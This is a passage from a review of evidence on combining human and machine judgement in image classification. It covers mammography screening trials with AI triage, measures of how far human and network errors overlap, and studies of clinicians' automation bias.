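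These results come from a simulation in which Leibig and colleagues took the radiologists' decisions from old records and assumed that everyone would accept the program's confident classifications. The data also contained only cancers that screening had found, so the single radiologist's 87.2 per cent is a share of the cancers that two radiologists found together. Cancers that both had overlooked did not count, even if the program would have detected them. The study compared its results with those of a single radiologist, although German screening uses two. Vara, a company that sells the program, funded the study and employed several of the researchers.

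CoDoC, a system that Dvijotham and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the same idea to existing diagnostic programs. It uses a program's confidence scores to decide when to rely on the program and when to turn to a clinician, without changing the program itself. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a similar approach to judging how far liver scarring has progressed from CT scans. Radiologists were better at diagnosing cirrhosis, the most advanced stage, while the program was better at early scarring. A decision model divided the patients between them, reducing the number a radiologist had to assess by 73.7 to 92.0 per cent.

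### The Swedish randomised trial

The best prospective evidence comes from the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, it randomly assigned about 106,000 women at four sites in southwest Sweden to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each woman's mammograms, as usual, without AI. In the other group, a commercial program called Transpara scored each examination from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10.

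This is a milder form of deferral than the one Leibig and colleagues simulated. At least one radiologist read every mammogram, and the score determined whether a second did. The radiologists in MASAI also received advice from the machine. They knew the score from the start, and for examinations scoring 8 to 10 they could turn on marks around suspicious areas after a first look. For the 1 per cent with the highest risk, they were told to recall the woman unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

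In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues (2023) published a safety analysis of the first 80,000 women in their trial. They had been prepared to stop the trial if reading most mammograms only once missed too many cancers. Screening found 244 cancers in the AI group and 203 in the control group, a difference just short of statistical significance (*p* = 0.052). A later review, *Augmentation or erosion?*, therefore treats the analysis as evidence that detection had not declined, but not as proof that it had improved.

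*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports clearer results from the full trial. Radiologists found 338 cancers among 53,043 women in the AI group and 262 among 52,872 in the control group, so they found 29 per cent more per woman screened with AI. They recalled 1,110 women in the AI group and 1,027 in the control group. Nearly all the additional recalls were of women who had cancer, since there were 772 false alarms with AI and 765 without. Radiologists made 44 per cent fewer readings in the AI group, 61,248 compared with 109,692.

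Some cancers found at screening would never have harmed the woman, so finding more cancers is not a benefit in itself. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of *interval cancers*, which come to light after a clear result and before the next screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a rate of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. These rates correspond to 82 and 93 cancers, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. The ratio of the two rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. This narrowly met the trial's aim of ruling out an increase of more than 20 per cent, but the apparent decrease could be due to chance.

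Sensitivity was 80.5 per cent with AI and 73.8 per cent without, and specificity was 98.5 per cent in both groups. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, which gives 338 out of 420 for the AI group and 262 out of 355 for the control group. Random assignment should have given the two groups nearly the same number of cancers. Screening with AI found 76 more, but the AI group had only 11 fewer interval cancers. The other 65 may include cancers that the control group's next screening will find, some that would never have caused trouble, and some that reflect chance. Hernström and colleagues' results are somewhat reassuring, because most of the additional cancers were small invasive ones, and although cancers confined to the milk ducts (in situ) rose from 45 to 68, the lowest grade of these did not increase.

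MASAI shows that a combination of people and a program can replace two-person reading with less work for radiologists and no loss of accuracy, and probably with some gain. It cannot show whether the combination makes fewer errors than the program alone, because the trial had no group whose mammograms were read only by the program. Jessie Gommers, quoted by AJMC, a journal on managed care, saw the results as a possible case for easing radiologists' workload, but not as support for replacing radiologists. The trial also tested sorting, scores and marks together, so it cannot show how much of the gain came from dividing the work and how much from the program's advice. All the readings took place in one department, with 16 radiologists, one program and one make of X-ray machine.

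The safety analysis allows a rough calculation of what further deferral might do. Of the 39,996 women in the AI group at that point, 30,464 had scores of 1 to 7. One radiologist read each of their mammograms, leading to 259 recalls and 6 detected cancers. If the program had cleared all of these women by itself, screening would have detected 238 cancers in the AI group instead of 244, still more than the control group's 203, with up to 253 fewer false alarms. Some of the recalls followed symptoms the women had reported, so they would have happened anyway. The 6 cancers are a minimum, because a single radiologist who knew the score was low may have overlooked others.

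### Voluntary use in Germany

*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) describes PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 German screening sites. PRAIM was more than four times as large as MASAI but was not randomised. It used a later version of Vara's program, with the two thresholds that Leibig and colleagues had proposed.

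Two radiologists read every examination in both groups. Each radiologist chose whether to use Vara's software for each examination, and an examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of its two readers had used it. The program tagged more than half of the examinations as normal, and the radiologists could see the tag in their worklists. If a radiologist using the software judged an examination normal but the program scored it as highly suspicious, the safety net displayed an alert marking the suspicious area, which the radiologist could accept or reject.

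With AI, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.7 without, an increase of 17.6 per cent. They recalled 37.4 women per 1,000 with AI, compared with 38.3 without it. Radiologists accepted 1,077 of the safety net's 2,233 alerts, and these led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. They also found 20 cancers among the examinations in the AI group that the program had tagged as normal.

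| | MASAI, without AI | MASAI, with AI | PRAIM, without AI | PRAIM, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists per mammogram | 2 | 1 for scores 1–9, 2 for score 10 | 2 | 2 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 women | 5.0 | 6.4 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Recalls per 1,000 women | 19.4 | 20.9 | 38.3 | 37.4 |

The PRAIM figures depend on a statistical correction. Some radiologists used Vara's software to get quickly through the examinations tagged as normal, then switched to their usual software for the rest. The researchers learned of this during the study and had to change their analysis plan. They compared examinations that were about equally likely to end up in either group, based on who read them and how the program tagged them. Before the correction, radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 6.0 in the control group, and recalled 44.5 women per 1,000 with AI against 38.4 without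 it. The correction is reasonable, and a range of checks gave similar results, but the finding that recalls did not increase depends entirely on it.

PRAIM has not yet reported interval cancers. More than half of the increase in detection came from in situ cancers, which rose from 0.8 to 1.4 per 1,000 women, so overdiagnosis is a bigger concern here than in Sweden. The study also did not show how much work AI saves. Radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on examinations tagged as normal and 67 seconds on others, but the researchers could not time the control group, and easy images take less time anyway.

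PRAIM also had no group whose mammograms were read by the machine alone. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if nobody had read the examinations tagged as normal, detection would still have been 16.7 per cent higher than without AI, recalls would have been 15 per cent lower, and radiologists would have had 56.7 per cent less to read. This estimate is the closest either study comes to testing full deferral, but it was calculated after the fact by a team that included Vara's staff. Both studies therefore provide evidence of augmentation but do not settle whether there was complementarity.

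Results from Denmark support the same conclusion. The review *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* reports that after the national programme introduced AI, detection rose from 7.0 to 8.2 cancers per 1,000 examinations, false alarms fell from 2.39 to 1.63 per cent, and readers' workload fell by a third. A before-and-after comparison cannot rule out that other changes over the same period contributed to these results.

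### What a routing rule needs to know about people

Estimating *h* requires a record of what people decide without help on images whose true labels are known. For cancer screening, this takes a long time to collect. To measure a radiologist's sensitivity to within about 5 percentage points either way, a clinic needs roughly 200 cancers if the true figure is about 85 per cent. At 6 cancers per 1,000 women, about 33,000 mammograms would include that many, more than six years' work for someone who reads 5,000 a year. Learning how sensitivity varies between kinds of image would take longer still. Once every radiologist works with the program, the clinic stops collecting unaided readings.

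Leibig and colleagues got round this by treating all radiologists as one average reader. That makes the rule practical but less accurate than it could be, since an expert should receive more of the images than a beginner. MASAI made one crude allowance for experience by letting only radiologists with more than two years of it read mammograms alone. Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, propose a routing model for teams whose members have different strengths. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) and *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) continue research on the problem. Such methods need records for each person, so they make the shortage of data worse.

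Estimates of *m* go out of date as well. Transpara's makers had calibrated it to give each score to about a tenth of examinations, but in MASAI it gave 21 per cent of them a score of 1 and only 7.2 per cent a score of 10. The trial therefore sent fewer mammograms to two readers than the calibration implied. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when British researchers tried out Google's mammography program at 12 screening sites, the images differed from those in their earlier tests and they had to reset the threshold.

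Software updates have a similar effect. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of Transpara on Norwegian data. The older version, which MASAI used, gave the top score to 87.1 per cent of the cancers that screening had found, and the newer one to 93.5 per cent. Under MASAI's rule, that update would send about 6 more cancers in every 100 to a second reader. This update was an improvement, but a clinic would have to check each new one to know whether it was too. Routing also fails if the scores do not separate right answers from wrong ones well enough, as happened with the text tasks that Shi and colleagues studied.

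### When people see a different mix of images

Deferral may also change *h*, which comes from people who were reading an ordinary mix of images. A radiologist who receives only the doubtful ones may become more suspicious, or more tired. This risk looked small in the simulation by Leibig and colleagues, because their rule removes both the clearest normal examinations and the most suspicious ones, and cancer was about as common among the rest as in screening overall.

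The contrast was much sharper in MASAI, where radiologists found a cancer in 1 of every 14 mammograms with a score of 10, but in only 1 of about 5,000 with scores of 1 to 7. A radiologist who read only those low-scoring mammograms full time would find roughly one cancer a year. Lång and colleagues had expected and wanted radiologists to adjust to these odds, missing fewer cancers when they knew cancer was likely and raising fewer false alarms when they knew it was very unlikely. The overall results fit that hope, since detection rose and false alarms did not. But Lång and colleagues also warned that radiologists might rely on the program too much once studies had shown it to be safe.

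PRAIM contains a hint of this. Among examinations that the program had tagged as normal, radiologists found 25 cancers out of 107,164 in the control group and 20 out of 154,891 in the AI group, or 2.3 and 1.3 per 10,000. The difference could have arisen because radiologists trusted the tag and looked less carefully. It could also be due to chance, since there were only 45 cancers in all, or to radiologists choosing which examinations to read with which software. Some radiologists in the control group had also seen the tag in their worklist before they switched software.

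## First question: how far human and machine errors differ

Pooling, human checking and deferral all depend on how much human and machine errors overlap. Vision researchers have measured this overlap since 2020, mostly to find out whether networks see as people do rather than to build hybrids.

### Error consistency

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of images on which two judges are both right or both wrong. It is misleading when both judges are accurate, because it is high even if they never fail on the same image. Two judges who are each right on 95 of 100 images agree on at least 90. Two judges who are each right on only 70 can also agree on 90, but only if 25 of each judge's 30 errors are on the same images.

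Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, corrected for this by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce. Their measure, *error consistency*, is Cohen's kappa, a statistic that social scientists use to compare raters. They applied it to whether each answer was right, not to the answers themselves:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

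The expected agreement is the chance that two independent judges are both right plus the chance that both are wrong. A κ of 1 means the judges fail on exactly the same images, 0 means their errors overlap as much as chance would produce, and a negative value means they overlap less than that.

In the invented joint outcome table, the person and machine were both right on 78 images and both wrong on 5, so their observed agreement is 83 per cent. With accuracies of 85 and 88 per cent, their expected agreement is 0.85 × 0.88 + 0.15 × 0.12, or 76.6 per cent. This gives κ = (0.83 − 0.766) / (1 − 0.766) = 0.27. The table compares that pair with three others.

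| Pair | Both right | One right | Both wrong | Observed agreement | Expected agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented person and machine | 78% | 17% | 5% | 83% | 76.6% | 0.27 |
| Two judges with 95% accuracy, no shared errors | 90% | 10% | 0% | 90% | 90.5% | −0.05 |
| Two judges with 70% accuracy, most errors shared | 65% | 10% | 25% | 90% | 58% | 0.76 |
| A1 and GoogLeNet on ImageNet | 90.1% | 7.9% | 2.0% | 92.1% | 88.8% | 0.30 |

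Klein, Meven and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency*, give κ a simple interpretation for two equally accurate judges. A κ of 0.3 is what would result if the second judge copied the first judge's successes and failures on 30 per cent of the images and performed independently on the rest. For such judges, κ is also the same as the error correlation, and it fixes the oracle error. If each judge is wrong on a share *e* of the images, the share that both get wrong is

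*b* = *e*² + κ·*e*(1 − *e*)

When accuracies differ, κ is harder to interpret, because the difference limits how high κ can be. Suppose a machine is wrong on 5 images in 100 and a person is wrong on 25, including the 5 the machine gets wrong. The person can't correct any of the machine's errors, yet κ is only 0.27. The invented pair has the same κ, but there the person could correct 7 of the machine's 12 errors. A low κ therefore doesn't guarantee that a person can correct a much more accurate machine's errors.

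### People agree with people, and networks with networks

In 2020, Geirhos and colleagues used data from an earlier experiment in which ten people had sorted altered pictures into 16 categories, such as car, dog and chair. Each picture appeared for a fifth of a second. The set included 160 line drawings, 160 black silhouettes and 1,280 *cue-conflict* images, which combine the shape of one object with the surface texture of another. The team ran 16 standard networks on the same pictures, along with CORnet-S, which is designed to imitate the primate visual system.

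The table shows κ for the cue-conflict images. The last column illustrates what each value means for a hybrid by applying the formula for *b* to two judges who are each wrong on 25 per cent of images.

| Pair | κ | Oracle error if each judge is wrong on 25% |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 0.331 | 12.5% |
| Person and AlexNet | 0.080 | 7.8% |
| Person and ResNet-50 | 0.068 | 7.5% |
| Person and CORnet-S | 0.066 | 7.5% |
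| CORnet-S and ResNet-50 | 0.711 | 19.6% |

A perfect referee could thus remove more than two-thirds of the errors made by either member of a person-network pair, but only about a fifth of those made by a network paired with another network. On all three kinds of altered picture, networks' errors resembled one another even more than people's did. The highest value, 0.793, came from two networks of different families, with 121 and 18 layers. Geirhos and colleagues noted that combining such networks may help less than one would hope. In Steyvers and colleagues' tests with noisy photographs, correlations were also lowest between a person and a network.

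Networks that did better on ImageNet did not make more human-like errors on cue-conflict images or line drawings. Their errors were more human-like on silhouettes but less human-like on ordinary ImageNet photographs, although only two people had labelled the photographs. CORnet-S, which its makers had presented as the best current model of part of the primate visual system, failed on almost the same images as the ordinary ResNet-50.

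### Whether machine errors are becoming more human

*Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision* (Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues, 2021) was a much larger follow-up. It compared 85,120 judgements made by 90 people in a laboratory with those of 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures. Some of the models had been trained on hundreds of millions of images, compared with about a million for the standard ones.

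The best models now matched or exceeded human accuracy on most of the sets, but their errors had become more like people's on only some of them. On sketches, silhouettes, line drawings, cue-conflict images and pictures with the fine detail blurred away, more accurate models also made more human-like errors. CLIP, a model that learned from 400 million images and their captions, came closest to people overall. On the other 12 sets, which included rotated pictures and several kinds of noise, the gap stayed large, and the errors of more accurate models were no closer to people's.

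Part of the convergence on the first five sets may come from how κ is calculated. People were more accurate than the models there, so a model that improved also moved closer to human accuracy, which raised the upper limit on κ. But accuracy cannot fully explain CLIP's result, because Noisy Student, a model trained on 300 million images, was more accurate than people overall and still had a low κ with them.

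Klein and colleagues later recalculated these results with confidence intervals, which the original comparison of models lacked. The results still showed a gap between people and machines, but no longer supported many of the differences between models. Even with 400 images, the interval for one pair of judges is about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the gap between people and machines. Klein and colleagues recommend at least 1,000 images per judge. Few hospitals could collect that many with confirmed diagnoses and unaided readings.

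Studies of vision-language models, which take pictures and text as input and answer in words, have had mixed results. *Human-centered evaluation of data visualization understanding in vision-language models* (2025) compared people and models on six tests of reading charts. On every test, the error patterns of two halves of the human participants resembled each other much more than the models' error patterns resembled people's. Reading a chart also takes arithmetic and knowledge of conventions, so this result may be weak evidence about errors in recognising objects.

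Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, tested 45 models, including recent ones from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, on 80 of the silhouettes from the earlier experiments and compared them with the original answers of the ten human observers. On these images the average κ between two people was 0.489. Although 34 models were more accurate than the average observer, only four reached that level of consistency with the group. The last column of this table shows the share of images that the model got wrong and an average observer got right, calculated from the published error rates and κ.

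| Judge | Error rate | κ with the observers | Model wrong, observer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average observer | 28.1% | 0.489 (two people) | not applicable |
| ResNet-50 | 26.2% | 0.315 | 12.6% |
| CLIP | 25.0% | 0.453 | 9.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 22.5% | 0.536 | 6.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 22.5% | 0.589 | 5.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 18.8% | 0.329 | 7.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 21.2% | 0.389 | 8.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 17.5% | 0.319 | 6.9% |

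Some recent models thus fail on much the same silhouettes as people do, which no network did in 2020. But the trend is not steady. Claude Opus 4.6's errors were the most similar to people's of all 45 models, while its two successors were only slightly closer to people than ResNet-50, a 2015 design. With only 80 images, many of the differences between models could be due to chance. Silhouettes were also one of the five kinds of picture on which the gap between human and machine errors had already narrowed by 2021, so recent models may differ more from people on the other 12. Neither study tested medical images.

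### Why people and networks fail on different images

Networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture, while people rely mainly on shape. In most photographs, shape and texture indicate the same object, since an elephant has both an elephant's outline and an elephant's skin. In cue-conflict images they indicate different objects, so the κ of 0.07 for a person and ResNet-50 on these images shows how much their errors can differ, but probably overstates how much they differ in ordinary use. A1 and GoogLeNet had a κ of 0.30 on unaltered photographs.

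A network that relies on shape may still see differently from people in other ways. Geirhos and colleagues tested five networks that had undergone *adversarial training*, which teaches a network to withstand tiny changes designed to fool it. Networks given stronger adversarial training relied more on shape but coped worse with random distortions. Rotating the pictures by 90 degrees cut accuracy by 50 per cent.

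People and machines also make different errors because their knowledge and experience differ. A1 made four times as many errors as GoogLeNet on fine distinctions such as those between dog breeds, which few people have studied. But people are better than deep networks at recognising familiar objects in unusual poses if they have enough time, according to an experiment by Ollikka and colleagues that Klein and colleagues cite. The experiments on error consistency allowed only a fifth of a second per picture, so they may have missed some of what people can contribute.

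People also make errors that have little to do with the image, because they get tired, lose concentration or click on the wrong label. Such lapses lower κ even between people who see in the same way. Suppose two people both find the same 10 images in 100 too hard, and each also fails on 10 of the other 90 through lapses. Each would make 20 errors, about 11 of them shared, and κ would be only 0.44. Human κ values between 0.3 and 0.5 are therefore compatible with very similar vision. In a hybrid, any second judge can correct these lapses, whether it is a machine or another person.

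A network's errors are more systematic. Most classifiers always give the same answer for the same picture, so running one twice corrects nothing. A second network may not help much either if it learned from the same pictures. On line drawings, Geirhos and colleagues found a κ of 0.68 between ResNet-50 and VGG-16, two different designs trained on the same photographs. κ was only 0.10 between two copies of ResNet-50, one of them trained on photographs redone in the style of paintings. The contrast was smaller on other pictures and almost disappeared on silhouettes (0.71 and 0.67). The researchers suggest that networks trained on the same data learn the same shortcuts, meaning clues that work on the training pictures but fail elsewhere. Changing the training data may therefore work better than changing the design for getting two networks that make different errors.

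People and machines share some causes of error, such as ambiguous pictures and wrong reference labels. The resulting shared errors raise κ and the oracle error, and combining the two judges cannot remove them. If the roughly 5 wrong reference labels among A1's and GoogLeNet's photographs all counted as errors for both, correcting them would reduce the shared errors from 30 to 25 and κ from 0.30 to 0.26.

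### Human-like machines as partners

Many vision researchers want machines to make the same kinds of errors as people, because such machines would be better models of human sight. Designers have a practical reason too. Athreya and Malladi point out that developers already use vision models to judge charts on behalf of human readers, which works only if the model groups colours and shapes as readers do. People may also find a machine easier to trust if they can imagine making its mistakes themselves.

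In a hybrid, humanlike errors are a drawback. On the 80 silhouettes, Claude Opus 4.6 made 18 errors, and an average observer would have been right on about 4 of those images. Claude Opus 4.7, whose errors were less humanlike, made 15, and the observer would have been right on about 6. With a perfect referee choosing between the person's answer and the model's, the pair would have made about 9 errors with Opus 4.7 and 14 with Opus 4.6. These are differences of a few images, but they illustrate how a model whose errors resemble its user's can be easier to accept and less useful as a second opinion.

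A machine is a good partner if it shares few errors with the person, so being different is not enough. Of the models in the table, ResNet-50 left an observer the most to correct, but mainly because it made the most errors. With a perfect referee, an observer paired with ResNet-50 would still have made about 11 errors, more than one paired with Claude Opus 4.7. A developer can reduce the number of shared errors by making the machine more accurate on images people find hard. Improving it on images people already get right makes the machine better alone but does not reduce the shared errors.

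### The claim of a sharp threshold

In their 2026 preprint, Guo and colleagues go much further and claim a cut-off for the error correlation, ρ*, above which no rule based on answers and confidence can help. For two equally accurate judges who do little better than chance, they put the cut-off at roughly their accuracy. For *K* labels they divide it:

ρ*(*K*) ≈ ρ* / √(*K* − 1)

When ρ* is 0.75, the cut-off is 0.25 for ten labels and 0.19 for 16 labels. For ImageNet's 1,000 labels it would be 0.02, which would rule out almost any human–machine pair.

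The cut-off of 3.2 for judges with 80 per cent accuracy is one of many impossible values that the preprint's general formula gives. For two judges with equal accuracy *a*, the formula simplifies to *a*²/(1 − *a*), which exceeds 1 whenever accuracy is above 62 per cent. Such a cut-off excludes nothing, because no correlation can exceed 1. Guo and colleagues nevertheless use the near-chance version of the formula for radiologists with 75 per cent accuracy and conclude that an error correlation of 0.80 would make any gain impossible.

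The rule for many labels fails on a simple example. Suppose two judges sort 100 images into 16 categories, each is wrong on 20, and both are wrong on 10. Their error correlation is 0.375, about twice the supposed cut-off. Exactly one of them is right on 20 images. If that judge is also the more confident one on 14 of these, following the more confident judge gives 10 + 6 = 16 errors, fewer than the 20 each makes alone. This calculation doesn't depend on the number of labels. If anything, more labels should help, because two judges who are both wrong will less often choose the same wrong label, so their agreement is better evidence that they are right. The rule's proof assumes a particular bell-curve model of confidence, which real judges may not follow.

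Earlier results also count against the rule. A1 and GoogLeNet had an error correlation of 0.30, far above 0.02. Yet following GoogLeNet on similar-looking animals and A1 on everything else might have cut A1's 76 errors to about 55, on an optimistic estimate. This method could use the answers alone, by checking whether GoogLeNet had named a breed or species, so it is one of the methods that supposedly cannot succeed. On photographs with 10 and 16 labels, Kerrigan and colleagues' merged answers beat both judges in all 12 pairings.

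The preprint's main evidence comes from the noisy photographs by Steyvers and colleagues. Pairs below the cut-off of 0.19 gained 4.2 percentage points on average, and pairs above it gained 0.3, with a confidence interval from −0.2 to 0.8. A gain that shrinks gradually as correlation rises would produce the same two averages. If Klein and colleagues are right about the width of the intervals, the 200 images each participant labelled are too few to place a pair reliably on one side of the cut-off. The preprint also reports 4,000 pairs, but 145 participants and 20 models can form only 2,900. It tests the two-label case on CIFAR-10H, which has ten categories.

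A different kind of threshold appears when nobody knows how good the machine is. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* considers a person and a machine who each estimate a quantity, such as the result of an experiment. If the person knows how both sets of estimates relate to the truth, any information from the machine that the person lacks can improve the final estimate, even if their errors are positively correlated. If the person knows only that the machine's estimates have at least some minimum covariance with the truth, positively correlated errors become a serious obstacle. A gain is then certain only if

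covariance of the two errors < (minimum covariance of the machine's estimates with the truth) × (1 − *r*²)

where *r* is the correlation between the person's estimates and the truth. The last factor is 0.36 for a person with an *r* of 0.8 and about 0.10 for one with an *r* of 0.95, so an expert can tolerate much less overlap than a beginner before the machine's help becomes a gamble. Data on how both have done on the same past cases would remove the need for this condition.

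## Second question: whether people notice when the machine is wrong

When a machine advises a person, the pair benefits from making different errors only if the person keeps a right answer after the machine suggests a wrong one. But advice pulls people's answers towards the machine's, so they become more accurate when the machine is right and less accurate when it is wrong. Many experiments report only the average of these two effects, which can hide the loss in accuracy.

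### How accuracy can rise while corrections fall

In the invented example of 100 images, the machine was right on 88 and the person on 85. Suppose the person now labels the same images while seeing the machine's answers.

| Images | Person right, unaided | Person right, with advice |
|---|---|---|
| Machine right (88) | 78 | 86 |
| Machine wrong (12) | 7 | 3 |
| All (100) | 85 | 89 |

The person's accuracy rises by 4 points, and the pair beats the machine by 1 point. But the person now corrects 3 of the machine's errors instead of 7, the person and the machine are both wrong on 9 images instead of 5, and the error correlation rises from 0.28 to 0.76. A perfect referee choosing between the machine's answers and the person's would be right on 95 images with the person's unaided answers, but on only 91 with the assisted ones. Nobody can recover the lost corrections unless the person's first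 answers were recorded.

If *m* is the machine's accuracy, the change in the person's accuracy is

*m* × (change where the machine is right) + (1 − *m*) × (change where the machine is wrong)

When the machine is right on 88% of images (*m* = 0.88), each percentage point of accuracy people gain on those images makes up for 7.3 points lost on the images it gets wrong. The more accurate the machine, the more its advice can reduce how often people correct its errors while a study still reports an overall improvement.

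### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested how radiologists respond to wrong advice. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, which the radiologists believed came from a new AI system. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to establish trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

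The first two columns of figures show the shares of mammograms that the radiologists rated correctly. The other columns convert these shares into numbers of mammograms, assuming that the shares apply to the last 40 mammograms.

| Radiologists | Right when suggestion right | Right when suggestion wrong | Wrong suggestions corrected (of 12) | Right suggestions spoiled (of 28) | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
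| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 2.4 | 5.7 | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 3.0 | 5.2 | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 5.5 | 5.0 | 71% |

The supposed AI was right on 28 of the 40, or 70 per cent. On this estimate, two of the three groups did worse than someone who copied every suggestion, and the very experienced radiologists did barely better. The very experienced radiologists were about as likely as the others to accept a correct suggestion, but much more likely to reject a wrong one. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow suggestions that made a mammogram look more suspicious than it was.

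The published figures compare readings with right and wrong suggestions, not readings with and without suggestions, so the gap between 80 and 20 per cent does not measure how much harm the wrong suggestions did. The 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions may have been harder to rate anyway. The system's faultless start was also misleading, because a system with 70 per cent accuracy would get its first 10 cases all right only about 3 times in 100. *Augmentation or erosion?* warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the system was simulated.

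AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* (2026) describes a pilot study by Yan Chen and colleagues at the University of Nottingham. Ten readers examined test mammograms without AI and then, six weeks later, with a commercial program that marked suspicious areas and scored each out of 100. The program had missed a cancer in 14 of the final 60 cases and raised a false alarm in another 14.

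On the 14 cancers that the program missed, the readers' median sensitivity fell from 71 per cent without AI to 39 per cent with it. For a reader at the median, that means missing 4 or 5 more cancers. The study of LYNA could not test for this danger. Eye tracking showed that with AI, readers looked at slightly fewer points per second on these mammograms (0.44 compared with 0.47) and spent slightly less time on each point. These differences are consistent with readers searching less carefully, but they seem too small to explain the fall in sensitivity.

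On the false alarms, the readers' specificity rose from 21 per cent without the program to 39 per cent with it. Chen and colleagues think that people may dismiss a false mark more easily than they notice a missing one. Low scores from the program may also have reassured the readers. On one normal mammogram, the program's three marks scored only 35, 35 and 10, and the number of readers who wrongly marked something for recall fell from six to two. A third possibility is that the readers became less willing to recall women in the second round, which would lower sensitivity and raise specificity. The study cannot rule this out, because everyone read without AI first.

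False alarms can mislead beginners. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for aneurysms, bulges in the brain's arteries, on 20 scans, each read with and without AI. The program's false alarms marked harmless features that resemble aneurysms. Inexperienced readers rated those scans "unremarkable" 63 per cent of the time without AI and 23 per cent with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 60 to 47 per cent, and very experienced readers stayed at 63. Each group gave only 30 ratings in each condition, but the effect shrank with experience, as Dratsch and colleagues also found.

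### Skin lesions and the choice of display

How an AI's advice is presented matters as well as its accuracy. In *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition*, Tschandl and colleagues (2020) compared several ways of showing clinicians an AI's opinion of a skin lesion. Clinicians benefited more from seeing a probability for every possible diagnosis than from seeing similar pictures with known diagnoses. A later review, *Human-AI interaction in skin cancer diagnosis*, cites the experiment as a case in which clinicians with AI support were more accurate than either clinicians or AI alone. But Tschandl and colleagues found that faulty AI could mislead clinicians at every level, including experts.

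The best way to display the machine's output probably depends on the decision. According to *From P4 medicine to P5 medicine*, a full list of probabilities suits choosing among several diagnoses, while a single probability of malignancy can be enough for a yes-or-no decision, such as whether to take a biopsy.

In a more recent test, seeing the full list of probabilities made clinicians more accurate, but not more accurate than the program alone. In *A multimodal vision foundation model for clinical dermatology* (2025), 41 clinicians sorted magnified photographs of skin lesions into seven categories. Their accuracy rose from 69 to 80 per cent when they saw the probabilities from a program called PanDerm, which scored 81 per cent alone. The least competent clinicians improved by 17 per cent and the most competent by 6 per cent. We cannot tell from these averages whether the clinicians noticed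 PanDerm's errors, because a group that adopted most of its answers would have scored about the same.

### A task on which people did notice

In one experiment with images, people made nearly the best possible use of advice. In *An Empirical Investigation of Reliance on AI-Assistance in a Noisy-Image Classification Task*, Tejeda Lemus, Kumar and Steyvers (2022) gave 132 online workers a task like the one the Irvine group had used to test pooling. Each person sorted 256 distorted photographs into 16 everyday categories, with a network's help on 192 photographs and without it on 64.

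The researchers trained three versions of the network, one less accurate than people, one about as accurate and one more accurate. They gave each participant one version. The screen showed all 16 labels, with a darker green for those the network gave a higher probability. Participants chose a label, rated their own confidence and then saw the correct answer.

All three networks made people more accurate, including the one that was less accurate than people working alone. With each network, people's accuracy was close to that calculated for a perfect referee, who picks the correct answer whenever either the network or an unaided person gives it. People also did much better than the network on photographs where they reported low confidence, so they were not simply copying it when they felt unsure.

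Tejeda Lemus and colleagues conclude that the participants showed no automation bias. Their direct test was lenient, because it compared participants with someone who always follows the network, and a person can follow it too often without following it every time. The results near the ceiling are stronger evidence for their conclusion. But participants could have exceeded that ceiling, because the shading also showed the network's second and third choices, which could help a person whose first guess was wrong.

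The researchers suggest three reasons for the good result. People are experts on everyday objects and know how good they are at recognising them. Having to rate their confidence made them think again. They also learned when to trust the network by seeing the correct answer after each photograph. The experiment did not vary these separately, so any one of them might account for most of the effect.

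The first reason would explain much of the contrast with mammography. Someone who sees the label "oven" next to a blurred bear can see that it doesn't fit. A radiologist who sees no mark on a mammogram has nothing to check against the image and must search all of it to find anything the program missed. Advice is safer when checking an answer is much easier than finding one. This is a reason to be cautious about applying laboratory studies with household objects to hospitals, which mostly use programs on images that are difficult to check.

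### Explanations

Designers often add explanations to an AI's recommendations, hoping that people will reject a recommendation if its explanation is bad. *Does the Whole Exceed Its Parts?* (Bansal et al., 2021) found that explanations made people more likely to accept a recommendation whether it was right or wrong.

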